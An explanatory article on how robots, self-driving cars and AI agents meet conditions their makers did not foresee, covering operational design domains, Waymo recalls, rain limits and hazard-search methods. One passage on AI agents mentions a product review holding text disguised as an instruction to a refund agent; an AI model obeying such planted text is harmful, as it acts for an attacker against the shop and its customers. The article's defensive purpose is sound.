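# Handling unforeseen operating conditions in robots, self-driving vehicles and AI agents

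## Why the conditions of use cannot all be foreseen

An action-capable AI system changes the world directly, by moving a machine or by operating real software and accounts. Examples include robots, self-driving cars and AI agents, which are software systems built on an AI model that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a payment account. Engineers design and test these systems for the conditions they can think of, such as road types, weather, objects on a warehouse floor or web page layouts. In use, the systems also meet conditions that no one listed, and some listed conditions that they still handle badly. Handling unforeseen operating conditions is the part of safety engineering that deals with these cases. Most of the public evidence comes from road vehicles, because their failures happen where people can see them and their makers file recall reports with the US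 road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

The makers of such a system usually begin by stating its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which they intend it to work. For automated driving, the usual definition comes from the industry standard J3016, as quoted by DGITM (2022), a French government transport directorate. It covers limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular road features. An ODD might be urban streets in one city, in daylight and without snow. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) listed the factors they had found relevant to validating autonomous vehicles. The list runs to several pages and includes the slope of the road, funeral processions and smashed insects on a sensor, but they still expected it to be incomplete.

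### Change, unexpected use and residual risk

Better lists of operating conditions would still be incomplete, for three independent reasons. Environments change after a product is released, people use products in ways their makers did not predict, and some risk remains after every design measure. Even if the environment never changed and users followed every instruction, a machine would still carry some risk.

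Change matters especially for systems that learn from data. Developers often assume that the data in training, testing and operation all come from the same statistical distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) contrasts this "closed-world assumption" with real deployments. In operation, a camera mounting may wear and begin to vibrate, or fog may be thicker than the worst the designers allowed for. A covariate shift changes p(x), the mix of inputs x, but not p(y|x), the correct label y for a given input. This happens when a vision model trained on daytime pictures is used at night. In a concept shift, the inputs look the same but the correct label changes, as when a city turns a lane that taxis could use into a bus-only lane.

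The job can also change while the surroundings stay the same. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, a cleaning robot and a medical delivery robot encounter different things in the same hospital corridors. Conditions can change faster for AI agents, since a website's owner can redesign its payment page overnight without telling anyone whose software depends on it.

Machine safety has long used the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for the kinds of unexpected use that makers must plan for. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010) defines it as use that the designer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. The EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, uses nearly the same definition and adds interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. That addition matters for agents, which increasingly deal with one another's outputs.

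Foreseeable misuse covers only what a maker could have predicted, and people also do things a maker could not have. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for American roads that someone imports to the United Kingdom, where the vehicles, the weather and the road layout all differ from what its designers assumed. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society lists among recent robotaxi incidents a car that failed to detect a stowaway in its trunk. A human driver might well have noticed. Once such a case is public, the next manufacturer can hardly call it unforeseeable, so what counts as foreseeable misuse expands with experience but always lags behind it.

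Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO distinguishes the risk left after the designer's measures from the risk left after everyone's, including the user's training, supervision and extra guards. In ISO's sequence of measures, designers first try to remove a hazard, then put safeguards around hazards they cannot reasonably eliminate, and then inform users about what remains. Residual risk is rarely zero because some hazards are inherent in what a machine does. For example, a vehicle that moves people at road speed can injure them, however it is designed.

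Residual risk, the risk left after protective measures are taken, also includes the risk from conditions nobody identified, because protective measures address only identified hazards. Nobody has quantified this part of the risk. Whether the residual risk is acceptable is a question for law and public judgement as much as engineering. The concept also applies to software agents, but ISO's standard does not, because it counts only injury and damage to health as harm and so excludes financial losses, such as those caused by an agent that empties a bank account.

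### Counting the combinations

Even a fixed world with a complete list of factors would defeat exhaustive testing. Suppose a team describes driving conditions with 20 yes-or-no questions: is it raining, is it dark, is the sun low, is a police officer directing traffic, and so on. The number of distinct combinations is

2^20 = 1,048,576.

Simulating all 2^20 combinations of 20 yes-or-no factors takes about two years at one minute each. But few real factors have only two values. Rain can be absent, light or heavy, and with three values for every factor there are 3^20 combinations, or about 3.5 billion, which would take more than 6,600 years to simulate. Conditions also change during a trip. Even with yes-or-no factors, if each trip can begin in one combination and end in another, there are 2^40 cases, or about 1.1 trillion. A relevant yes-or-no factor missing from the list doubles the true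 number of combinations, and the test results don't show that it is missing.

These figures overstate the practical difficulty in some respects, because computers can run simulations in parallel, many combinations are impossible, and many others differ in ways that don't affect the machine. But engineers have to know which factors interact before they can set any combination aside. Koopman and Fratrik warn that a combination can be dangerous even when engineers have dealt with each of its factors individually.

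The power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 fits that warning closely. Nearly one-third of the city lost power, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's driverless taxis treat traffic lights without power as four-way stops and occasionally ask for a confirmation check. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to the company statement that Stanford CIS reproduces, but the requests for confirmation all came at once. The resulting backlog delayed some replies, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had designed for a single dark signal, but thousands at once, with cars relying on a shared service for answers, were a different condition.

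Koopman and Fratrik argue that even unlikely combinations of conditions matter, because in a large fleet unlikely events happen frequently to some vehicle. Waymo's fleet had 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). In a fleet that size, a situation that each car meets once in ten years would occur about 1.2 times a day. There are severe statistical limits on what a test programme can establish about events that rare.

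### The world, the stated domain and what the model learned

A system that learns from data has a learned boundary as well as the one people write down, and the two do not coincide. Hodge and colleagues draw the relation as nested regions. The largest is the world, W, which is everything the system could experience. Inside it is the stated domain, C, for which the makers have to provide assurance. Inside C is M, the region the model has learned, which only approximates C. Within M there are further gaps, B, where the model goes wrong because of its structure or the way its developers trained it.

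Their example is a component that recognises traffic signs, in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the stated domain, so the makers never promised that the car could read it. A rare European sign is inside the domain but appears in so few training images that the model may never learn it, which puts it inside C and outside M. The model may also fail to learn a sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, which puts that sign in B. If a sign makes up one image in a thousand, misreading it every time lowers overall accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point.

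An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the data a model was trained on. The rare European sign is out-of-distribution for the model even though it is inside the operational design domain. A check that the car is in the right country, on the right kind of road and in permitted weather will therefore pass without detecting that the sign is unlike the training data.

The gaps in B are harder to classify. Hodge and colleagues count them as out-of-distribution relative to the model, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe B as in-distribution data that leads to wrong inferences. This matters in practice because an alarm that measures only how much an input differs from the training data can fail to go off for a sign that was in that data.

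A narrower domain makes C smaller and easier for M to cover. At the other extreme, level 5 on the usual scale for driving automation means full automation with no limits on place or weather. C then equals W, so the makers cannot treat any condition as out of scope.

### Unimagined, judged too rare, or known and mishandled

People call a condition unforeseen when nobody imagined it, when somebody imagined it but judged it too rare to design for, or when the makers knew about it and the system mishandled it anyway. Each case needs a different remedy.

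A maker can search deliberately for conditions nobody imagined and turn some of them into known ones. Useful protections against the rest work without anyone having to name the condition, such as a cap on speed or spending, or an alarm for unfamiliar inputs. If someone dismissed a condition as too rare, the maker needs to recheck that estimate. Koopman and Fratrik ask for a rigorous justification of any such judgement. A judgement that was sound for a trial of fifty cars may be wrong for several thousand. If the system mishandles a known condition, the maker needs to repair the fault, gather evidence that the repair works, and keep the system out of that condition in the meantime.

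Risk researchers have a similar classification. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, uses "black swan" for an extreme event that is surprising relative to someone's knowledge. The term covers events unknown to everyone, events unknown to the assessor but known to others, and events whose probability the assessor judged negligible. The second kind is worth adding because it takes little effort to remedy. Koopman and Fratrik published their lists partly so that companies would stop suffering losses from problems others in the industry already knew about.

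Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, want to reserve "black swan" for events unknown to everyone, because they think the wider use leads to poor risk management. Their worry seems justified for machines in service. An operator who treats a known hazard as a surprise will look for better ways to cope with surprises instead of fixing the defect.

Closed freeway lanes are a familiar hazard of this kind, and Koopman and Fratrik listed construction zones in 2019. In November 2026 three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways. This came after restrictions and corrective actions that followed similar incidents on 18 May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October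 and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or an injury. Waymo had not finished a fix and took its cars off freeways nationwide.

School buses are another example. Every driver learns to stop for one that is letting children off, but Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company decided to recall software that did not do so reliably. These failures are consistent with Waymo's claim, which Rivers repeats, that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, because an average over all driving can be very good even if the cars repeatedly fail in one uncommon condition.

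Other cases are hard to classify. In Phoenix in December 2023, a Waymo car hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle across two lanes. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. The company called the scenario rare, but a rare scenario may or may not have occurred to an engineer beforehand. Outsiders seldom have the design records needed to find out.

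### Physical action and shared software

Mistakes of this kind are more serious when the system can move physical objects. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, point out that AI systems with bodies can do immediate and irreversible physical damage, without malice and sometimes without a hardware fault. In one of their examples, a humanoid robot sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it has not predicted what will happen. They also describe the "reality gap", the persistent difficulty of getting a model trained in simulation to behave as intended in the physical world.

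The operator of a software agent can try an action on a copy of the database, hold a payment until a person approves it, or restore a deleted file from a backup. The operator of a robot lacks these options because nobody can copy a street exactly or undo an injury. The difference is one of degree, since an agent's actions can also be final. For example, it may send an email to the wrong people or transfer money that the recipient will not return.

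In both physical and digital systems, many copies run the same software and so share the same weaknesses. In Phoenix, the tow truck did not stop after the collision, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. The software had not changed, so the same scene produced the same error. Shared caution can also cause problems. Autonomous vehicles are generally programmed to stop when they are unsure, as Fortune (2025) noted in its report on the San Francisco power cut. This rule is sensible for one car on a quiet street, but it blocks traffic when dozens of cars follow it at the same junctions.

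One correction can repair every car that shares the same software. Waymo began sending out its correction for the towed pickup nine days after the two collisions and had updated the whole fleet by 12 January 2024, about a month after them. But every car on the road has the defect until its update arrives.

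## Stating the conditions a system is built for

The makers of an automated vehicle write its operational design domain (ODD) early because testers, regulators and customers work from it. The J3016 definition of an ODD covers only the conditions the designers intended the vehicle to operate in. *OpenODD*, a proposal from the car-industry association ASAM for writing ODDs in a computer-readable form, warns against confusing the ODD with the operational domain, its term for the actual conditions outside the car. If a car's ODD ends at light rain and a storm begins, the operational domain changes while the ODD stays the same, so the car is running in conditions it wasn't designed for.

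Regulators have begun to require makers to document the conditions a system is built for. The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The draft of the UN's global rules requires makers to describe geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The UN working group lists a shared vocabulary for those descriptions among the topics the first version does not address (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS IWG*), so two makers may both comply with documents that are hard to compare.

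### Attributes, limits and defaults

Outside the UN rules, the road-vehicle standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a vocabulary that sorts operating conditions into three groups. Scenery is everything that stays in place, such as the type of road, its lanes, its surface and its junctions. It includes traffic lights and movable bridges, because they change without leaving their location. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are things that move, including other road users and the vehicle itself. A developer chooses attributes from the three groups and gives each one a value or a range, with boundaries precise enough that two people would draw them in the same place. For a motorway feature, ASAM gives the example of a four-lane divided road in dry conditions.

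ISO distinguishes this specification, the ODD, from the target operational domain, which is the real conditions where someone plans to use the vehicle. A buyer can compare the two before signing a contract. If the town has tram tracks and the ODD doesn't include them, the maker needs to plan how the vehicle will respond when it meets them. ISO expects some gap in every practical case because no ODD covers everything in a real place.

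The writer of an ODD also has to choose a default for conditions the document doesn't mention. In ASAM's terms, a permissive ODD allows every condition it does not exclude, and a restrictive one excludes every condition it does not allow. In ASAM's example, a permissive ODD with no entry for lane width allows a lane 1.5 metres wide, which is probably too narrow for an ordinary car. A restrictive ODD with the same omission allows no lanes at all, so testers notice the mistake on the first day. The restrictive default is safer because a forgotten entry reduces service rather than safety, but it makes the document longer. ASAM proposes a mixture of the two, with explicit exceptions in both directions.

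Neither default helps with a condition missing from the vocabulary. ASAM concedes that an ODD can be complete only relative to the list of attributes used to write it. If that list has no attribute for smoke, a restrictive ODD does not exclude smoke in any useful sense, because nobody has programmed the car or instructed the tester to check for it.

Koopman and Fratrik catalogued many conditions that ordinary lists leave out. They started from the US road-safety regulator's 2017 guidance, which listed road types, geography, speed ranges, weather and "other domain constraints", and found that the last phrase covered a great deal. Their additions include lanes that reverse direction at certain hours, blue stop signs, traffic signals mounted sideways, temporary rules for a hurricane evacuation, the age of the map, and the local customs by which drivers negotiate with one another. They also ask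 makers to state how often they expect each condition or event to occur, and which rare ones, such as toll booths and police stops, the vehicle must still handle.

A boundary on a map doesn't settle these questions. Safe Autonomy's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems*, which reproduces part of the catalogue, gives the example of Canton Avenue in Pittsburgh, a partly cobbled street that is unofficially the steepest in the world. Cars slide down it in winter, sometimes backwards. The street is less than four miles from downtown, so a circle around the city centre can easily include it.

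### From "light rain" to a limit someone can test

Suppose the operational design domain of a driverless delivery van allows "light rain". A tester cannot use that entry, because weather services define light rain differently. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *rain* defines it as up to 2.5 mm per hour. Durham UK Weather's *How Heavy is 'Heavy'?* gives 0.5 mm per hour as the British upper limit for slight rain. A table from iHydro Sarawak (2026), a Malaysian state government service, classes 0.5 to 10 mm in an hour as light. Rain at 6 mm per hour is therefore heavy in Britain, moderate in the United States and light in Sarawak.

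Replacing the word with a rate helps only if the entry also gives an averaging period. If 2 mm of rain falls in an hour, the total is within the American Meteorological Society's hourly limit. But if it all falls in six minutes, the van is in rain falling at 20 mm per hour for those six minutes. The Society therefore also sets a limit of 0.25 mm in any six minutes. In this example, the van's maker chooses a limit of 10 mm per hour, averaged over one minute.

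The maker then needs evidence that the van works at that rate, usually from driving it under sprinklers. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that sprinkler settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm per hour at the CARISSMA outdoor test facility produced average measured rates of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm per hour. The ODD should give the measured rate rather than the setting, so a van that passed at the 10 mm setting should be listed at about 8.7 mm per hour.

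Even a measured rainfall rate leaves out drop size, which can also affect a sensor. In one experiment that Xia and colleagues review, a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, received fewer returns from a target as artificial rain grew heavier, but the number of returns partly recovered at 120 mm per hour. The experimenters attributed this to changes in the nozzles, which had altered the size and pattern of the drops. ASAM's sample definition of heavy rain specifies both a rate above 5 mm per hour and drops more than 1 mm across. The van example gives only the rate for simplicity, but a real entry would need both.

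In service, the van also has to estimate how hard it is raining. Karlsson, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Rainfall Estimation from Automotive Lidar*, trained a model to estimate the rainfall rate from the stray returns that raindrops cause in a lidar's output. They collected data in a Japanese rain hall, from a parked vehicle and a moving one, with the rain set to 15, 30 and 50 mm per hour. After they discarded the least certain 4.5% of estimates, the typical error was 2.42 mm per hour, measured as root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight.

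The van must therefore act before its estimate reaches 8.7. If the errors follow a bell curve with no bias, a margin of two such errors, about 4.8 mm per hour, leaves roughly a 2% chance that the true rate exceeds the estimate by more than the margin. Allow another 1.0 for rain that gets heavier while the van looks for somewhere to stop. The threshold is then

8.7 − 4.8 − 1.0 = 2.9 mm per hour.

The finished entry states that the van operates in rain of up to 8.7 mm per hour, averaged over one minute, that it estimates the rate by lidar, and that it begins to leave service when the estimate reaches 2.9 mm per hour. A tester can check each part. The drawback is that the van will often stop in rain it could have handled.

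The allowance of 1.0 is a guess that a forecast could replace. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) describes a system that repeatedly estimates the probability that conditions will be outside the ODD a few steps ahead. It issues an ordinary warning when that probability passes a low threshold and a critical warning when it passes a higher one. A van with this kind of forecast could work closer to its limit in steady drizzle than it could with a storm approaching.

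Suppose the maker had kept the American limit of 2.5 mm per hour. The same subtraction gives 2.5 − 4.8 − 1.0 = −3.3, so no reading, even on a dry day, would give the required confidence that the van was inside its limit. A tester with good instruments could check this precise limit in a rain hall, but the van could not apply it on the road. The maker could fit a better instrument, show that the van is safe in heavier rain and raise the limit, or exclude rain altogether and detect only whether any is falling. It could also write the limit in terms of something the van measures well, such as the distance at which it still detects a pedestrian-sized object. That distance is more directly related to the hazard than the rain is.

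Karlsson and colleagues expect their model to be specific to one type of lidar, so a change of supplier would mean measuring its error again. They also note reports that instruments similar to their reference instrument overestimate rainfall by 19% to 37%. An overestimate of that size during the sprinkler test would make the van seem more capable than it is.

### How written limits fail

Rainfall can be measured with an instrument, but a vehicle cannot observe some other limits in time, such as the grip of a road surface it has not yet reached. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes what can happen when an automated vehicle reaches the edge of its operational design domain (ODD). A remote operator may take over as planned, or the vehicle may detect the edge and begin a safe stop. If it doesn't detect the edge, it keeps driving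 outside the conditions it was designed for. ISO's ODD standard does not cover monitoring requirements, so a well-formed ODD can include a limit that nothing on the vehicle measures. Each limit therefore needs a stated method for detecting when it has been reached.

Makers also tend, with good reason, to write limits around failures they already know about. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, cites cameras that work poorly in bright sunlight at oblique angles, and recommends using operating experience to decide which entries need more detail. But an ODD that grows only in this way can look thorough while giving no information about conditions that haven't yet caused a failure.

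Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, raise a deeper objection, that the written domain does not match what the model has learned. People write ODDs in human categories such as fog and rain, whereas a trained model works on arrays of numbers. In their example, an image-recognition model labelled a picture of street art as a bus. No sensible ODD would list such a picture, while fog, which it would list, may affect the model less than it affects a person. They argue that tightening the written list will at best "plug a few more holes" and may create false confidence. They would rather probe the trained model to find out where it works, although they admit they are unsure how feasible this is. Until someone shows that it is feasible, the written ODD remains the only version a regulator can read, and its makers should treat it as a hypothesis about where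 the model works.

Excluding a condition from a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) also doesn't prevent the vehicle from encountering it. The Waymo cars that entered closed freeway lanes near Burlingame would have needed to recognise the closure before a rule against driving in construction zones could help. Companies often narrow an ODD after an incident, but this protects people only if the vehicle can detect the excluded condition.

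Conditions can also change during a task, and a state that was safe a moment earlier may no longer be safe. The German research organisation Fraunhofer gives an example in *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs*. German learner drivers are taught to keep a gap in metres equal to half their speed in kilometres per hour, which is 50 metres at 100 km/h. People leave more room when it rains. An automated car keeps the distance its safety model prescribes, and the right distance changes as soon as the road is wet.

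A simple model shows the size of the problem. If both cars travel at speed v, the following car reacts after t seconds, and the two cars can brake at rates a₁ (following) and a₂ (leading), the gap needed to avoid a collision is

d = vt + v²/(2a₁) − v²/(2a₂).

Suppose both cars are travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) and the following car has a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. On a dry road where both brake at 8 m/s², the last two terms cancel and d is about 42 metres, so a 50-metre gap is enough. If rain reduces braking to 5 m/s² for the following car and 6 m/s² for the leading car, which has better tyres, d rises to about 55 metres. The following car is now 5 metres too close, although neither its driver nor its software has done anything. It can drop back, but the car ahead may brake before it has done so. Fraunhofer's researchers therefore set thresholds for the braking capacity the car must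 have during the change and for the time it may take to become safe again. If the car can't meet them, it should stop the trip. Listing "dry" and "wet" as permitted conditions in an ODD does not show that passing from one to the other is safe.

### Robots and agents that take tasks in plain language

A vehicle does nearly the same task in widely varying surroundings, whereas a household robot or an AI agent may get a new task from its user every few minutes, in ordinary speech. In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins offer a method that isn't limited to cars, and they apply it to a robot that carries small packages indoors. They define the robot's surroundings, its capabilities, and the scenarios in which it will use those capabilities. A change to any one of these means checking the other two again.

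They begin with very little detail, because describing every object in an office by size, colour and texture would overwhelm the analyst. The first draft might say only that there are moving things and fixed things, and that the robot must detect both. They add detail when a safety analysis shows a need for it. For example, it may not matter whether water comes from rain or a spilled drink, but water on the floor can make the wheels slip and water on a lens can block the camera's view. Analysts can decide which of these to include once they know the robot's tyres, cameras and tasks.

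Machine-safety standards also start from the task. ISO's *Safety of machinery* defines a machine's intended use by the instructions supplied with it, and calls for the designer to set limits on its use, space and working life before assessing the risk. ISO 13482, the 2014 standard for personal-care robots, sorts them by purpose into mobile servants, devices that physically assist a person, and machines that carry a person. This works when the designer can describe the machine's purpose, but the owner of a humanoid robot that accepts any spoken request decides much of its purpose after the sale. Following the instruction "Bring me the pan" may be dangerous if the pan is full of hot oil, even when both the request and the object are permitted.

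The maker can narrow this by listing kinds of task, maximum weights, forbidden objects and the people who may be present. A request such as "tidy up" must then be translated into separate actions, and the robot must check each one against the limits. ISO's three groups of road conditions also work fairly well for such a list, and for one for AI agents, as the table shows. ISO's road-vehicle standard covers only the car column, and the other two columns are analogies.

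| Group | Self-driving car | Household robot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed surroundings | Road type, junctions, surface | Rooms, stairs, furniture | Sites, applications, accounts |
| Environment | Rain, light, connectivity | Light, noise, water on the floor | Service outages, page language, response times |
| Things that move or act | Drivers, cyclists, pedestrians | Residents, children, pets | Other users, other agents, changing prices |

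The operator of an AI agent commonly lists the tools it may call, the sites it may open and the actions it may take. Such a list is better than an ODD for a car in that its boundary is exact and always observable, because a separate program can compare every request with the list and refuse any that is not on it. The list can also easily be restrictive by default. However, the purpose of these permissions is to limit the harm an agent can do, not to state where it works.

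A bare permission list is much like the circle around Pittsburgh. It establishes where an agent may act, but leaves out conditions that affect whether it acts correctly there. For example, an agent that may issue refunds on one shop's website is still within its permissions when the page switches from dollars to yen, when two customers have the same name, or when a product review contains text written to look like an instruction to the agent.

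The operator can attach some of those conditions to each action. For example, it can allow refunds in dollars, up to $50, on orders less than 30 days old, where the account and order number match. A program can read most of these values exactly, so the operator is in a better position than the van's maker. But the order may ship after the agent checks it and before the agent pays, so the program should check again at payment. Some conditions can't be measured dependably, such as whether someone is deceiving the agent. For those, the operator faces the same choice as the van's maker does with a rain limit that can't be measured, and may have to exclude the action or require a person's approval.

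### Broad training as an alternative to lists

Some developers would question the value of stating these conditions. People drive in new cities and cook in unfamiliar kitchens without a written list of conditions, and a model trained on sufficiently varied data might do the same. These developers would argue that lists are always incomplete, exclude many situations the model could manage, and use categories that don't match the model's real weaknesses. Ryan and McDermid's argument supports the last point. If the model copes with places it has never seen, the effort of listing attributes might be better spent collecting more varied data.

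Recent robot tests support this view. In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a plain-language instruction into robot movements. Its training data included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, along with a much larger amount of other robot and web data. The company had robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the data, including some in three real homes, and scored how much of each task they completed. Scores rose with the number of training locations. At about 100 locations, they were close to the scores of a version trained in the test locations.

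In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Models that are not specialised for robots can now control one too. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes.

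These results justify wider domains than engineers could have defended a few years ago. Engineers still need to state the domain, because a success rate is meaningful only for the mix of conditions that produced it. Anyone relying on the results from unseen homes has to know what kinds of homes they were, which tasks the robots attempted and who was present. A list of these conditions is an ODD, though a much shorter one than Koopman and Fratrik's catalogue would suggest. Likewise, the factory figure applies only to packing parts on those production lines, and the simulated figure doesn't show how well the same model would control a physical robot.

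An average success rate also combines failures of very different kinds. At 96% success, a robot that makes 500 attempts in a shift fails about 20 times. The factory may accept 20 dropped parts, but it won't accept 19 dropped parts and one blow to a worker, even though the success rate is the same.

The case for broad training is hardest to make for rare conditions. Success in a new but ordinary home, with the usual cupboards, cups and daylight, shows that the model can handle a new arrangement of familiar things. It is little evidence that the model can handle a toddler asleep under a blanket or a freshly cleaned glass door. Varied training data will contain some such cases, but neither the developer nor the buyer can tell which ones from an overall score. A condition that arises in one task in a thousand has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 100 randomly chosen tasks, so a robot would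 usually get the same score on a test of that size whether it handled the condition well or badly.

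## Searching for conditions nobody has listed

A team can test the conditions listed in its operational design domain (ODD) one by one, but to find the conditions it left out, it needs methods that don't start from that list. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, calls for such a search. It covers "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as when low sun blinds a camera.

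The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the team knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Once someone discovers a hazardous scenario, a redesign may make it harmless. In *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), the team first tests the known hazardous scenarios and then searches for unknown ones. The aim is to shrink the unknown hazardous area until the maker can show, with sufficient confidence, that the risk from it is acceptable.

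Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) point out in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the size of an area is the number of scenarios in it, not the risk they pose. Suppose a vehicle has 100 hazardous scenarios that would all cause equal harm. Ninety of them each occur once in 10 million hours, and the other ten each occur once in 100,000 hours. A team that finds and fixes the 90 rare ones removes 90% of the scenarios but only about 8% of the risk.

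### Analysis before any driving

Structured hazard analysis needs only a design, so a team can start with it. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls the machine, which commands it receives and what information comes back. For each command, they ask what would happen if it were missing, unsafe, badly timed or applied for the wrong length of time, and then look for what could cause each of these problems.

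The dark traffic signals in San Francisco give an example of a control loop. A car stops at a junction and sends images to a remote assistant, who confirms that it may proceed.

| Problem with the confirmation | Possible result | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| It never arrives | The car blocks the junction | The mobile network is down |
| It arrives when moving is unsafe | The car pulls out in front of a fire engine | The images don't show the fire engine |
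| It arrives late | A pedestrian has stepped out since the assistant looked | Hundreds of cars are waiting for answers |
| It stays in force too long | The car also applies it at the next junction | The software doesn't tie it to one place |

Analysts can get from the row on late answers to the backlog of December 2025 without having to think of a power cut. STPA is good at finding problems like this, where every part works and the trouble comes from how the parts interact. However, the example looks easier in hindsight, because analysts who had drawn one car and one assistant would have had no queue in their diagram. STPA also doesn't estimate how strongly or how often the parts interact, according to *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023). STPA carries over well to AI agents, because analysts can ask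 the same questions about an agent's command to issue a refund.

The team then looks for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose a weakness in a system that has no fault. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, did this for the emergency brake of a test robot with four lidars. They started with a dry road, clear weather and one stationary object, then added one condition at a time from a database based partly on the standard's list. Heavy snow could shorten the lidars' range, so the robot would detect the object too late. Fog particles could register as an object and make the robot brake unnecessarily.

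Heavy rain could cause a collision even if the lidars work perfectly, because a wet road can lengthen the robot's stopping distance. The robot's software assumes a response time of 1 second, during which the robot may accelerate at 2 m/s², followed by braking at 5 m/s². From 50 km/h, the robot would then stop in about 40 metres. If a wet road cut the braking rate to 3 m/s², the robot would need about 57 metres, but its software would still allow only 40. This kind of analysis finds such broken assumptions but not conditions missing from the database, and adding conditions one at a time misses combinations such as fog on a wet road.

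Recorded data can show that the experts' list is incomplete. Adee and colleagues, working with lidar recordings made mostly on European highways, asked two experts what causes a lidar system to miss objects. They named causes such as weather, reflections and objects hidden behind others. The researchers built a statistical model from these causes and used it to find the scenes that the causes explained badly, on average under 4% of the test scenes. In one round the experts examined 62 such scenes and could suggest a new cause in 33. They proposed traffic density most often, along with vehicle dimensions, and also noticed cars loaded on a trailer. Adding traffic density to the model reduced the number of badly explained scenes by about a quarter.

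The method works only on what the recordings contain. The recordings had 863 data points from urban roads and 199,645 from highways, so the experts couldn't tell whether city driving was a cause of missed objects. They found no explanation in the other 29 scenes.

ISO 21448 also requires the team to consider foreseeable misuse. The best guide is what people have done with similar products, which can be found in complaints, accident reports, online videos and accessories for sale. In 2018 the US road-safety regulator told the seller of a steering-wheel weight to stop selling it, because drivers could use it to defeat a car's check that their hands were on the wheel. This research is less help with a household robot that has few predecessors. For AI agents, how people use office software is some guide, since people who click through warnings without reading them will probably approve an agent's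 requests in the same way.

### Simulation that searches for failures

Once a simulator exists, a program can look for failures that the analysts didn't think of. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way in which a system can fail. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing on a two-lane road. The search program controls everything random in the simulation, including how the pedestrian moves, and the driving software responds. The search runs as follows:

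1. The program resets the simulator to a starting state, with the car 26 to 44 metres from the crossing and the pedestrian moving at up to 2 metres per second.
2. At each time step it chooses what the pedestrian does next. The simulator returns the likelihood of that choice and whether a collision has occurred.
3. The run ends at a collision or after 50 steps.
4. The program scores the run. Each step costs points, and unlikely movements cost more. A run without a collision costs another 100,000 points, plus 10,000 times the final distance between the car and the pedestrian.
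5. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, which adjusts its choices to improve a score, uses the results to plan better runs, and the cycle repeats.

The penalty for distance guides early runs towards near misses and then collisions. The penalty for unlikely movements favours runs in which the pedestrian hesitates over runs in which the pedestrian darts about at random, so the failures the program finds are plausible enough that the team should worry about them.

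Koren and Kochenderfer divided the possible starting states into 32 regions. Their program found 25 collisions when it started from the regions' centre points, but it found collisions in all 32 when it could start anywhere within a region. The most likely collision didn't start from a centre point, so a team that tested only a regular grid of cases would have missed it. *Navigating Dimensionality through State Machines in Automotive System Validation* (2024) also reports this weakness of grids.

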